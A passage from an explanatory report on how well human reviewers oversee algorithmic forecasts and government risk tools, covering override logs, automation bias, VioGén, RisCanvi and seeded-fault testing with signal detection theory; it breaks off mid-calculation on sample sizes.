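All three groups made the forecasts 5% to 8% worse on average, and the differences in accuracy between groups could be due to chance. The explanation did reduce the amount of adjustment. People with control over the patterns adjusted the fewest forecasts, but some of their changes were enormous. One careless drag of the weekly pattern could change both Mondays in the forecast period.

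The group that saw only the forecast was the most satisfied. The group with the most control reported understanding the model least, perhaps because the extra tools showed them how much there was to understand. They may have left forecasts alone because the model intimidated them rather than because they had good reason to trust it.

The experiment was a hard test for human judgment. Participants had no information that the model lacked, and the bonus encouraged them to gamble. The version without explanations also took less time, so it may have attracted experienced online workers who noticed that they couldn't lose money. Even so, adjustments improved the forecasts on average for products where Prophet had done worse than a simpler model. Participants corrected one Prophet forecast that was visibly too low.

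Other forms of control may work better. Feddersen cites research suggesting that people who can help choose the model or its settings are more satisfied and make fewer adjustments afterwards. For model B, a sensible starting point would be to show overseers how much each input contributed, let them change individual forecasts, and leave the underlying patterns to the model manager. Users may also stop trusting a model if its workings seem too simple, although a simple model can be the most accurate one available.

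### Knowledge, incentives and habit

The best reason to adjust a forecast is to add information the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a model that predicts whether somebody will go to the cinema. However good the model is, anyone who knows the person has just broken a leg can make a better prediction.

Specific knowledge seems to matter more than general experience. In one study that Feddersen reviews, knowing the product made sales forecasts significantly more accurate, but knowing only the industry didn't. In another, covering five companies, managers' forecasts explained on average 25% of the variation that statistical models left unexplained.

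The information also has to be missing from the model's forecast. If model B has already lowered tomorrow's forecast by 80 MW for a public holiday, an overseer who subtracts another 80 MW for the holiday counts it twice. An explanation that lists the holiday effect separately makes this mistake easier to avoid, which is a practical advantage of model B over model A.

Even real information can be hard to use. Participants in one experiment kept acting on rumours about future sales, although the rumours gave only the direction of the change and were right just 62.5% of the time. At the grid operator, a similar rumour could be that the steelworks might close early. Before changing the forecast, an overseer would need to know how likely the closure is and how many megawatts the steelworks uses.

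Many adjustments have little to do with information. Salespeople may lower a forecast so they can beat it later, or raise it to secure enough stock. Planners may change a figure to show that they have reviewed it. At the pharmaceutical company, managers adjusted forecasts partly because colleagues liked smooth-looking ones. Such adjustments can make sense for the person making them and still make the forecast worse.

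Google's planning for new servers involved both useful knowledge and poor incentives. According to Olavson, teams such as Search and YouTube supplied their own forecasts, which often differed from the finance department's by a factor of two. Planners had to guess whom to believe, and ended up with shortages of some components and surpluses of others.

His team first tried to remove people from the process. It spent several quarters building statistical forecasts but never used them, because their ranges were so wide that Google would have needed to triple its safety stock. The internal customers knew about future products, and past data could not replace that knowledge.

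For high-stakes planning, the team now compares customers' forecasts with statistical ones. If the two differ greatly, somebody has to explain the gap, and the people who approve the final figure are accountable for the costs of forecasting both too high and too low. This is a good way to deal with biased incentives, but settling a disagreement can take several forecasting cycles, which is too slow for the grid operator's overseers, who have an hour.

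They could at least record a reason for each override. Here is how 20 days with model B might look, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as before:

| Reason given (invented figures) | Overrides of faulty forecasts | Overrides of sound forecasts | Total error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a data fault | 40 | 5 | 7,900 MW |
| Knew of an event the model didn't | 18 | 12 | 3,360 MW |
| The forecast looked wrong | 2 | 78 | −1,160 MW |

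Dividing the total of 10,100 MW by the 2,000 forecasts gives the usual forecast value added, 5.05 MW. If overseers stopped changing forecasts that merely looked wrong, the forecasts would be better and forecast value added would rise to 5.63 MW, even though the hit rate would fall from 60% to 58%.

The operator could average hunches with the model's forecast instead of banning them. In the study of five companies, accuracy improved when managers' forecasts were combined with the model's. But if an overseer has found a broken feed, averaging is a bad idea because it would keep half of the 200 MW error.

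A prediction market is another way to combine opinions. Chakravorti and colleagues had people trade alongside algorithms on whether published scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. These mixed markets generally did as well as or better than markets with only algorithms, except in marketing and education, though each field had only five test studies. Each market ran for 12 hours, so this method would be of little use to overseers who must decide within a working day.

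The records of reasons will be less reliable once overseers know that one answer counts against them. An overseer who adjusts a forecast on a vague feeling can easily record an event as the reason. The operator should therefore check some of the recorded events afterwards, for example whether the steelworks really closed. It can also check the direction of the adjustments. Real events push demand both up and down, so an overseer whose changes are nearly all upward is probably adding a private safety margin.

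## Why records of human review can mislead

A hunch can look like a real reason in the override log, and most other records of human review can mislead in a similar way. Nominal oversight, which exists on paper but doesn't change outcomes when the system is wrong, can leave almost the same records as oversight that works.

### Sign-offs

A sign-off shows that somebody approved a forecast and when. This helps trace who was on shift when something went wrong, but it doesn't show that anybody read the forecast. An overseer at the invented grid operator could produce 100 sign-offs in a few seconds by selecting every region and clicking "approve".

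Something similar happened on a large scale in Australia, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. Between 2016 and 2019, a system known as Robodebt checked the income that welfare recipients had reported against their tax records, and differences often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices and not their accuracy.

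In France, too, the rights ombudsman reports that court rulings and research have raised questions about what the human involvement consists of in official decisions that are supposedly only "partially automated" (Défenseur des droits, 2025).

### One override rate, two overseers

An override rate looks like better evidence, because an overseer who changes forecasts is at least doing something. On an average day, model B's overseers override 3 of the 5 faulty forecasts and 4.75 of the 95 sound ones, which gives an override rate of 7.75%. Now suppose that another overseer picks 7.75% of the forecasts at random and overrides those:

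| (invented figures) | Model B's overseers | Random overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts overridden per day | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| Faulty forecasts among them | 3 | 0.39 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 7.75% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 7.75% |
| Average error after overrides | 36.95 MW | 42.70 MW |

The last row assumes, as before, that a hit removes all 200 MW of extra error and a false alarm adds 20 MW. The random overseer catches one fault every two or three days and raises the forecast error above model B's own 42 MW. A manager who saw only the override rate couldn't tell the two overseers apart.

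The reason is that the override rate $o$ mixes two other rates:

$$o = ph + (1-p)f$$

If 5% of forecasts are faulty, an overseer who overrides 7.75% of all forecasts could be catching any share of the faulty ones. The overseer could be overriding every faulty forecast and 2.9% of the sound ones, or no faulty forecasts and 8.2% of the sound ones.

An operator can't confirm good oversight from the override rate, but can rule it out when the rate is very low. If overseers change only 1% of forecasts when 5% are faulty, they catch at most a fifth of the faults.

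### What happens when the number becomes a target

Suppose a manager likes the figure of 7.75% and asks for at least eight overrides a day. On a quiet day, an overseer finds two faults and needs six more overrides to meet the target. Changing six sound forecasts in the usual way would add 120 MW of error in total, or 1.2 MW to the day's average. A more careful overseer would change each of the six by 1 MW, which does almost no harm but doesn't improve the forecasts either.

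Pressure not to override an algorithm is just as harmful. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Client advisors could override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. A low override rate in those offices might have looked like evidence that the algorithm was accurate.

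Review times are also better evidence of poor review than of careful review. An overseer who approves 100 forecasts in four minutes has not reviewed them properly. If the software records three minutes per forecast, the overseer may have checked the weather data or may have been doing something else. A minimum review time would mostly add idle time. It could also reduce the number of faults caught, because an overseer who has to spend three minutes on an obviously sound forecast has less time for a strange one.

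These indicators are most informative when nobody is rewarded for them, because the easiest way to improve the number is often to skip the work it was meant to measure.

### Written reasons and training certificates

A written reason shows that an overseer could say something plausible about a decision. A colleague can check a specific reason, such as "temperature feed stuck at 12°C since noon", against the data. But "consistent with recent demand" fits almost any forecast, so an overseer can paste it into every record. A language model could now write a different and more convincing version for each region. Organisations also tend to ask for reasons only when somebody intervenes, so there is no record of why overseers approved faulty forecasts.

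A training record shows that someone attended, and perhaps passed a quiz. A missing record is a bad sign. In a police evaluation published by West Midlands PCC (2023), the office of an English police and crime commissioner, officers said they had received too little training and written guidance before they had to use a risk-scoring tool operationally. But "training completed" could mean an hour of video about the menus or a week of practice on past failures. The practice is probably more useful, because in research cited by the EDPS, direct exposure to a system's failures during training reduced people's overreliance on it.

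### An experiment with hidden defects

Organisations can also ask reviewers how confident they are. To find out whether the answer means anything, somebody has to know which outputs were wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, arranged this by planting defects in computer programs. They distinguish three things that are easy to confuse:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, based on their own ratings.
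- Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as running tests, rereading the requirements or inspecting the code.
- Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

The researchers recruited 44 people with basic Python skills and analysed 36 of them, excluding six from a pilot and two with incomplete recordings. Participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated themselves as intermediate programmers. Each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that the automatic checks caught, and one with a silent defect that they missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They saw their results after the first round.

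In one task, a program meant to add up a customer's charges silently ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not expose this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Here is how far they got in each round:

| Silent-defect tasks in which participants... | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
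|---|---|---|
| did some check beyond the required one | 33 | 32 |
| checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

A log of whether people did extra checks would show almost no change between the rounds, at 92% and 91%. But the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%, because the checks were better aimed and participants understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement. In five cases, people had the evidence on their screens but didn't realise what it meant.

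Participants' confidence was of little use for telling whether they had fixed the defect. When they missed it, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they gave a rating. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, and seeing the first round's results didn't significantly change it.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were better, but only for comparing one person's reviews with each other. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. People who generally gave themselves high ratings weren't more thorough than others. An operator could therefore take notice when an overseer reports an unusually careless shift, but shouldn't rank overseers by their own scores. Even the comparison within one person is a little doubtful,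 because people rated themselves after the task, and finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have been spent on repairs after they found it. When they fixed the defect, they were not typing for 62% of the task, compared with 43% otherwise, probably because they were reading and thinking. A manager who judged diligence by keyboard activity might therefore have criticised the wrong people. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable indicators either.

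### From code to electricity demand

The 39% figure itself doesn't carry over to forecasting. The share of defects fixed depended heavily on which ones the researchers planted, ranging from 8% in one task to 75% in another. It also depended on who was checking, with self-rated beginners fixing 17% and advanced programmers 57%.

Programmers can run code to see whether it is wrong before they hand it over, but a grid overseer can't compare a forecast with tomorrow's demand in advance. The overseer has to judge it from indirect signs, such as a stuck temperature reading, and this might make faults harder to catch. However, overseers who have watched the same 100 regions for years know what a normal July afternoon looks like, whereas the participants were seeing each task for the first time.

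Faults were also far more common in the experiment. Four of every six programs had a defect, compared with 5 of every 100 forecasts. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If scrutiny fades that quickly, an overseer who sees about 19 sound forecasts for every faulty one is in a much worse position than the participants were. However, some participants said the tasks felt unimportant, and people whose mistakes could cause a power cut may stay alert for longer.

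The separation between activity, confidence and results seems likely to apply to forecasting too, because it is not specific to code. An overseer can compare every forecast with last week's demand and feel thorough without ever opening the weather data.

### Automation bias

A reviewer can produce perfect records in good faith and still miss most faults. One explanation is automation bias. The computer's answer arrives first and looks complete, so people accept it as the starting point and then ignore contradictory information or don't look for it. Time pressure makes this worse, and so does the computer's good track record, because checking rarely finds a fault.

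Experience doesn't reliably protect reviewers from being misled by an AI system's errors. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

People may also go along with a system because disagreeing is risky. Martínez Cristóbal, of Rey Juan Carlos University in Spain, says professionals disregard their own judgment because of automation bias and defensive pressures in the civil service. An overseer who approves a forecast of 1,000 MW can blame the model if demand turns out to be 1,200 MW, but one who had lowered the forecast to 950 MW would have to explain why.

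Both causes appear in the log as an approval, but they need different remedies. If the overseer is afraid, managers have to change how they react to overrides that turn out badly. If the overseer relies too much on the model, it may help to ask for an independent estimate before showing the model's figure, as some radiology departments do. The grid operator has only an hour before the schedulers commit generation, so it could do this for at most a few regions a day.

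Agreement with a model is automation bias only if the person agrees for the wrong reason. An agreement rate does not show why people agreed, although people often try to infer the reason from it.

### VioGén and the 95% figure

The most quoted agreement rate comes from Spain, where the police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk to victims of gender violence. An officer marks 35 indicators as present or absent, and a formula adds up their weights and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines what protection the victim gets. Eticas audited the system externally, using reverse engineering, because the ministry had not taken up offers of an internal audit. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers keep the automatic level in 95% of cases, and concludes that the algorithm in effect makes the decision.

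The figure is probably old. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same percentage to a 2014 study. The EDPS repeated it in 2025 as a finding of the audit, so these sources may all be reporting a single measurement.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the figure either. A perfect overseer of model B would override the 5 faulty forecasts and accept the 95 sound ones, so their agreement rate would also be 95%. To judge the oversight, we need to know how often the software was wrong and what officers did in those cases.

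Officers using VioGén also influence the risk level before the formula calculates it. An officer who believes a woman is in danger may mark a doubtful indicator as present, and the formula then produces a higher level that the officer has no reason to change. This judgment, good or bad, is never recorded as an override. Both accounts also mention only a power to raise the level, so an officer who thinks it is too high may leave no record of disagreeing.

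VioGén's inputs and outcomes are better reasons to worry about it. More than 80% of the women Eticas interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire, and many victims are in shock when they answer it. Eticas also counts 71 women murdered between 2003 and 2021 who had reported their aggressor but hadn't been given a risk level that brought police protection, though VioGén started only in 2007 and so played no part in the earliest cases. These problems would be just as troubling if officers had changed the risk level half the time.

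### RisCanvi and agreement by chance

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, whether inmates will reoffend. Professionals make the final decision and are free to disagree with the tool. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, the professionals' evaluations seem to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. "Great majority" is too vague to give an override rate, and even an exact figure would need careful interpretation, because much of the agreement could be due to chance.

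Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit based on data from the Catalan prison authorities, makes it possible to estimate how often a professional would agree with the RisCanvi risk tool without judging individual cases. The audit evaluated the algorithm's output, but not the protocol that staff follow afterwards. For violent reoffending, the full version of RisCanvi gave a high rating to 28% of people who went on to reoffend and to 10% of those who didn't. About 7% reoffended violently, so the tool must have given a high rating to roughly 11% of everyone. A professional who never rated anyone as high-risk would therefore agree with the tool on whether someone was high-risk in 89% of cases. One who gave high ratings to 11% of inmates at random would agree in about 80%.

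Agreeing with this tool wouldn't show good judgement anyway, since it rated 72% of the people who went on to reoffend violently as medium or low risk. Dribia explains that the thresholds favour few false alarms, even though this means missing many reoffenders. Reviewing cases one by one would not reveal that choice.

Agreement rates also leave out everyone the tool never assessed. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022 had no valid risk assessment at the time. Either nobody had done one or it had passed its six-month limit. The grid operator's override rate has the same gap if it covers only forecasts that reached an overseer.

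### Green's case against oversight rules

If records don't show whether oversight was good or bad, a rule that requires oversight may fail and also lead people to accept a bad system. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022).

Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and cites evidence that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. They follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often reject good advice. Green therefore argues that requiring oversight doesn't remove the danger, although officials and the public believe it does. An agency can then adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject, and if the tool causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who approved the output.

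Encouraging more overrides doesn't solve this, as the random overseer of model B shows. Green wants institutional oversight to replace human oversight as the main safeguard. Besides testing its oversight, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, and the public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could go ahead.

A tool that Spanish prisons use when deciding on temporary leave illustrates the danger. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) reports that the tool's predictions about who will abscond are right between 53% and 70% of the time, depending on the level of risk. The prison authorities confirmed only one change to it, in the early 1990s. Oversight rules may have kept it in use, but that is harder to establish, since public bodies also keep old software for lack of money or interest.

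### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS reaches a milder conclusion from similar evidence. Its paper lists twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers too optimistic, two about the technology, seven about how people and systems interact, and three about people. All of them could fail at the grid operator:

| Assumption | How it could fail (invented examples) |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in expected conditions | A heatwave is hotter than any day in the model's data |
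| It will hand unusual cases to a person | The model issues an ordinary-looking forecast from a frozen feed |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgment | Overseers adjust the model's figure slightly and never form their own |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | The overseer approves whatever appears |
| Operators have the authority to decide | Large overrides need a manager who has gone home |
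| People and machines work better together | Needless overrides cancel out the useful ones |
| Operators have the means to override | The new figure arrives after the schedulers have committed generation |
| Explanations improve oversight | A tidy explanation makes a faulty forecast look reasonable |
| Oversight makes up for a system's defects | The operator cuts testing short because somebody will check |
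| Operators know what to do | No guidance says when to override |
| Operators are able to do it | The fault is in the 90th forecast of the shift |
| Operators have the right intentions | Bonuses depend on approving forecasts on time |

The list makes a good checklist because most of these failures leave the usual records intact. It is weaker as evidence because the EDPS illustrates each assumption with a case in which oversight failed, such as Robodebt or the Boeing 737 MAX, and does not estimate how often oversight succeeds. Each assumption is also true of some systems.

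The paper seems to contradict itself on explanations. It warns that they can mislead, citing an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. But it later recommends that systems explain their decisions. The EDPS acknowledges the tension and asks for a balance.

### Replies to the sceptics

People with their own sources of information can evidently catch some errors, which counts against the claim that people can't do the job. Green himself discusses an example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect were more likely to depart from a risk score when a software fault had made it wrong. In the West Midlands evaluation, officers noticed people who should have had a high score and didn't, often because the software relied only on the force's internal database.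 But the EDPS cites field experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's. The evidence supports testing each oversight arrangement, which is part of what Green proposes.

Another reply is that critics compare oversight with perfection. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, whose team designed RisCanvi's original formula, argues that the tool reduces the justice department's errors in releasing inmates who might reoffend (Euronews, 2024). If that is right, a mediocre tool with mediocre oversight could still be better than what came before. Weak oversight can also be better than none. Model A's overseers catch only 20% of its faults, but they still reduce its average error from 40 to 38.95 MW.

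This is a good answer to anyone who wants to abolish oversight, but oversight could still legitimise a bad system. Model A's joint error is 38.95 MW, so it fails a limit of 38 MW. A manager who wants to use it anyway might point out that a trained person reviews every forecast. That is true, but the 38.95 MW already includes the effect of that review. Green's argument applies when someone credits oversight with more protection than its measured effect supports, or has never measured the effect.

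To improve the conditions for human review, the EDPS recommends giving operators enough time, real authority to override the system and protection from blame, along with regular external audits of how much they depend on the system. It also insists that oversight should complement a sound system rather than compensate for a defective one. These recommendations are sensible, but an organisation could turn most of them into more paperwork.

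A public review board can approve a 200-page justification as mechanically as a tired overseer approves a forecast, while its minutes record a thorough discussion. The board would do better to ask the agency for a number, such as how many of its last 50 known errors its reviewers caught before the errors caused harm.

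## Testing whether overseers catch faulty forecasts

Counting how many known errors reviewers catch tests only part of their job, because they also need to use sound forecasts. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, calls for tests of whether people use an algorithm's good advice and whether they correct its poor advice. To test both, an agency needs to give reviewers a mix of sound and faulty forecasts and have a way to combine the two results.

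Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, offers a way to test whether overseers catch faulty forecasts. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for human oversight. They point out that somebody must choose a standard of fairness before using it to detect unfair outputs. The standard is easier to choose in forecasting, where it is the error limit that separates faulty forecasts from sound ones.

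### Sensitivity and willingness to intervene

Suppose every forecast makes the overseer suspicious to some degree. Faulty forecasts look more suspicious on average, but a sound forecast can look odd and a faulty one can look normal. A graph of how often each level of suspicion occurs would show two overlapping bell curves, one for sound forecasts and one for faulty ones. The overseer overrides a forecast when suspicion passes a threshold.

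Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of all values lie below the centre, so $z(50\%)$ is 0. About 84% lie below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so $z(84\%)$ is about 1. Shares under 50% give negative numbers, and $z(5\%)$ is about −1.645. (Excel's NORM.S.INV function does the conversion.)

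The invented grid operator's overseers catch 60% of model B's faults and 20% of model A's, with a false-alarm rate of 5% in both cases:

$$d'_B = 0.253 - (-1.645) \approx 1.90$$

$$d'_A = -0.842 - (-1.645) \approx 0.80$$

Someone who overrides forecasts at random has a sensitivity of zero, because their hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same.

Sensitivity is separate from willingness to intervene, which depends on the threshold. If model B's overseers became more or less willing to override, their sensitivity could stay at 1.90 while both rates changed:

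| False-alarm rate (invented figures) | Hit rate | Error of model B and overseers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 38.85 MW |
| 5% | 60% | 36.95 MW |
| 10% | 73% | 36.59 MW |
| 20% | 85% | 37.25 MW |

The overseers are a little too cautious about overriding forecasts. Accepting twice as many false alarms would lower the error by about 0.4 MW, because catching a fault removes ten times as much error as a needless override adds. The best threshold for overriding would change if needless overrides added more error.

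Changing the threshold would barely reduce model A's joint error, though. With a sensitivity of 0.80, the overseers would have to override 29% of the sound forecasts to catch 60% of the faulty ones, and the joint error would rise from 38.95 to 39.53 MW. Even the best threshold would only lower it to about 38.7 MW. Model A's overseers need better information or more practice, whereas a change of instructions might be enough for model B's.

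The formula assumes both bell curves have the same width. It also fails if an overseer catches every fault or never raises a false alarm, because $z$ is then infinite. A common fix is to adjust the count by half a case, so 20 hits out of 20 become 19.5, or 97.5%.

The design of the screen can shift people's decision threshold without making them better at the task. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. Some had no help, some got recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, with or without extra explanation, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

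Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who got recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present, with thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 standard deviations lower than those of people without help. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those without help, but they took about 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 seconds for people who got only a recommendation.

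Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. The evidence for this is weak, because the participants were lay people and the study only found that those who knew more about the task didn't have significantly different thresholds. Their task was to find a theme, not to catch the AI's mistakes, so we can't tell which way a forecasting screen would move an overseer's threshold. The study is still a good reason to measure both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate when comparing two screens, because a new screen may raise the hit rate simply by leading overseers to override more often.

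### Choosing realistic faults

A seeded fault is a known error placed among forecasts to test whether overseers catch it. The faults need to resemble errors that could occur in practice, or the test will measure the wrong skill. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide a useful starting list in *TS-Fault*. They corrupted the input data of 21 forecasting models in four ways, at five levels of difficulty, and compared each forecast with the same model's forecast from clean data.

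| Type of fault | Invented example at the grid operator | Median rise in squared error, by model |
|---|---|---|
| A brief shock recorded at the wrong time | A spike in the meter readings arrives an hour late | 18% at most |
| Series that normally move together stop doing so | Two neighbouring regions respond differently to the same cold spell | 3% at most |
| Behaviour changes while data go missing | Meters drop out as the grid enters emergency operation | 9% to 87,000% |
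| A sensor fault spreads to other series | A stuck temperature reading distorts several regions | 8% to 10,000% |

The first two types did little harm to any model. All 884 cases in which the squared error rose at least tenfold came from the last two. (A tenfold rise in squared error means that the typical miss is about three times as large.)

A fault in the data doesn't always produce a faulty forecast. If the operator corrupts a meter reading and the forecast moves by only 2 MW, an overseer who approves it has done nothing wrong. The same fault can also affect two models very differently, so the operator should run each fault through both models and test overseers only on the forecasts that go wrong. If a broken feed ruins model B's forecast but doesn't affect model A's, model A's overseers have nothing to catch, and the result counts towards a lower fault rate for model A.

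Across the 21 models, those that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rankings. This is a reason to doubt the assumption behind the invented figures that models A and B have equal fault rates.

Zhao and colleagues constructed the faults they used instead of taking them from incident logs, and placed them where they expected the forecasts to depend most on the data. Some of the errors were so large that a simple range check would catch them. The grid operator should use milder versions that shift a forecast by about 200 MW, as its real faults do, and add past incidents from its own records. It should also include some faults that are hard to see, because a test made up of obvious ones will overstate how well overseers catch faults.

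### Running the test

Hospitals have a steady supply of new patients, so a researcher can slip in an extra case. The grid operator has a fixed list of 100 regions, and overseers would notice a 101st. It has to replace a real forecast on the overseer's screen, which makes the procedure more delicate:

1. The test manager picks a region at random and corrupts its input data. The model produces a forecast from the corrupted data, and the overseer's screen shows both.
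2. The software stores the real forecast separately, and a colleague reviews it, because the overseer being tested will never see it.
3. The overseer works through the day's forecasts as usual, without knowing which region contains the fault or whether there is one that day.
4. If the overseer overrides the seeded forecast, the software records the time and the new figure, then reveals the test. Otherwise the overseer might spend the next half hour on the phone to the weather service.
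5. The software withdraws the seeded forecast before the schedulers commit generation at 5 pm and sends them the real one. It should block seeded forecasts automatically, since a test that causes a power cut would be hard to defend.
6. The next day, the test manager checks that the seeded forecast would really have been faulty. Occasionally demand changes unexpectedly and the corrupted forecast turns out to be the better one.

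The test manager then scores detection, delay and correction. Detection is whether the overseer overrode the forecast in time, and delay is how long this took. The average delay covers only the faults overseers caught, so it can look good even when they miss all the difficult ones. The share of all seeded faults caught within 10, 30 and 60 minutes is a better measure.

Correction is the share of the extra error that the overseer removed. Suppose the real forecast is 1,000 MW, the seeded one is 780 MW and demand turns out to be 1,010 MW. The fault has raised the error from 10 to 230 MW, an extra 220 MW. An overseer who changes the forecast to 940 MW leaves an error of 70 MW and has removed 160 of the 220 MW, or 73%. This share matters for the choice of model because model B loses its lead if corrections remove only half the extra error.

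The false-alarm rate comes from the sound forecasts that the overseer reviewed on the same days, so it needs no seeding.

The operator could run the same test before choosing a model, while both candidates are on silent trial. The faults are then easy to withdraw because the schedulers don't use either model's forecasts. But the overseers also know the forecasts aren't being used, so they may not try as hard.

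### When faults are common or staff know about the test

People miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, airport screeners and radiologists look for targets that appear in 1–2% of cases or fewer, whereas a standard laboratory test has a target in half of its cases.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured how much the rarity of cancer affects whether radiologists find it, using a test much like a seeded-fault test. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones, with fictitious names and records, into the routine work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on one, the researchers revealed that it was a test case. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none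 reported recognising a test case. Adding these cases raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%.

Nine months after this ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. They knew it was a study, and half the cases showed cancer.

| | Routine work | Laboratory session |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
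| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight.

Evans and colleagues think the main reason is that people set a higher threshold for reporting something they rarely see. The rise in false alarms fits this, although it could be due to chance. But the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were taking part in a study, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The researchers argue that this should have made the radiologists less motivated, but people may concentrate better for three hours than for nine months.

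A test with too many faulty forecasts could badly mislead the grid operator. Suppose model B's overseers are given 20 faulty and 20 sound forecasts, and they respond by placing their threshold midway between the two curves. With a sensitivity of 1.90, they would catch 83% of the faults and override 17% of the sound forecasts. In daily work, with the same sensitivity, they catch 60% of the faults.

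Calculating the hit rate from the sensitivity in the test and the false-alarm rate in daily work can correct for this, but the radiologists' results suggest that the answer would often be too high. With a sensitivity of 1.90 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the calculation gives the right answer of 60%. The radiologists' sensitivity in the laboratory was about 1.8, which would imply a hit rate of 83% at their false-alarm rate in routine work, but their actual hit rate was 70%. Their sensitivity in routine work was only about 1.4, though with so few cases the difference from the laboratory could be chance.

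The safest course is to add faults slowly. One seeded fault a day would raise the grid operator's total from five faulty forecasts per 100 to about six, which probably wouldn't change anyone's threshold much. The operator can tell staff that the programme exists and how it will use the results, without saying when the faults will appear.

Many airports use software that inserts pre-recorded images of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, partly to improve screeners' detection of real threats, which seldom appear. Officials also use the results to identify screeners who miss too many. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. A screener might learn to spot the artificial images instead of the weapons. A grid operator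 testing overseers with planted faults would have the same problem if every fault were a temperature stuck at exactly 12°C.

Frequent seeding might therefore improve oversight as well as measure it. If so, the measured hit rate holds only while seeding continues, and overseers may catch fewer faults if the operator stops after a good result. Overseers might also assume that anything strange is a test, so the operator should tell them to act on every fault as if it were real.

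### How many faults are enough

Suppose that model B's overseers catch 30 of 50 seeded faults. The 95% interval around a hit rate $h$ from $n$ faults is approximately:

$$h \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}}$$

If overseers catch 30 of 50 faulty forecasts, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate might be anywhere from roughly 46% to 74%. The false-alarm rate is much easier to estimate because there are 95 sound forecasts a day. In 20 days the operator would have 1,900 of them, and a measured rate of 5% would have an interval of about 4% to 6%.

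Comparing two groups of overseers takes more faults. To tell hit rates $h_1$ and $h_2$ apart with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists), at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

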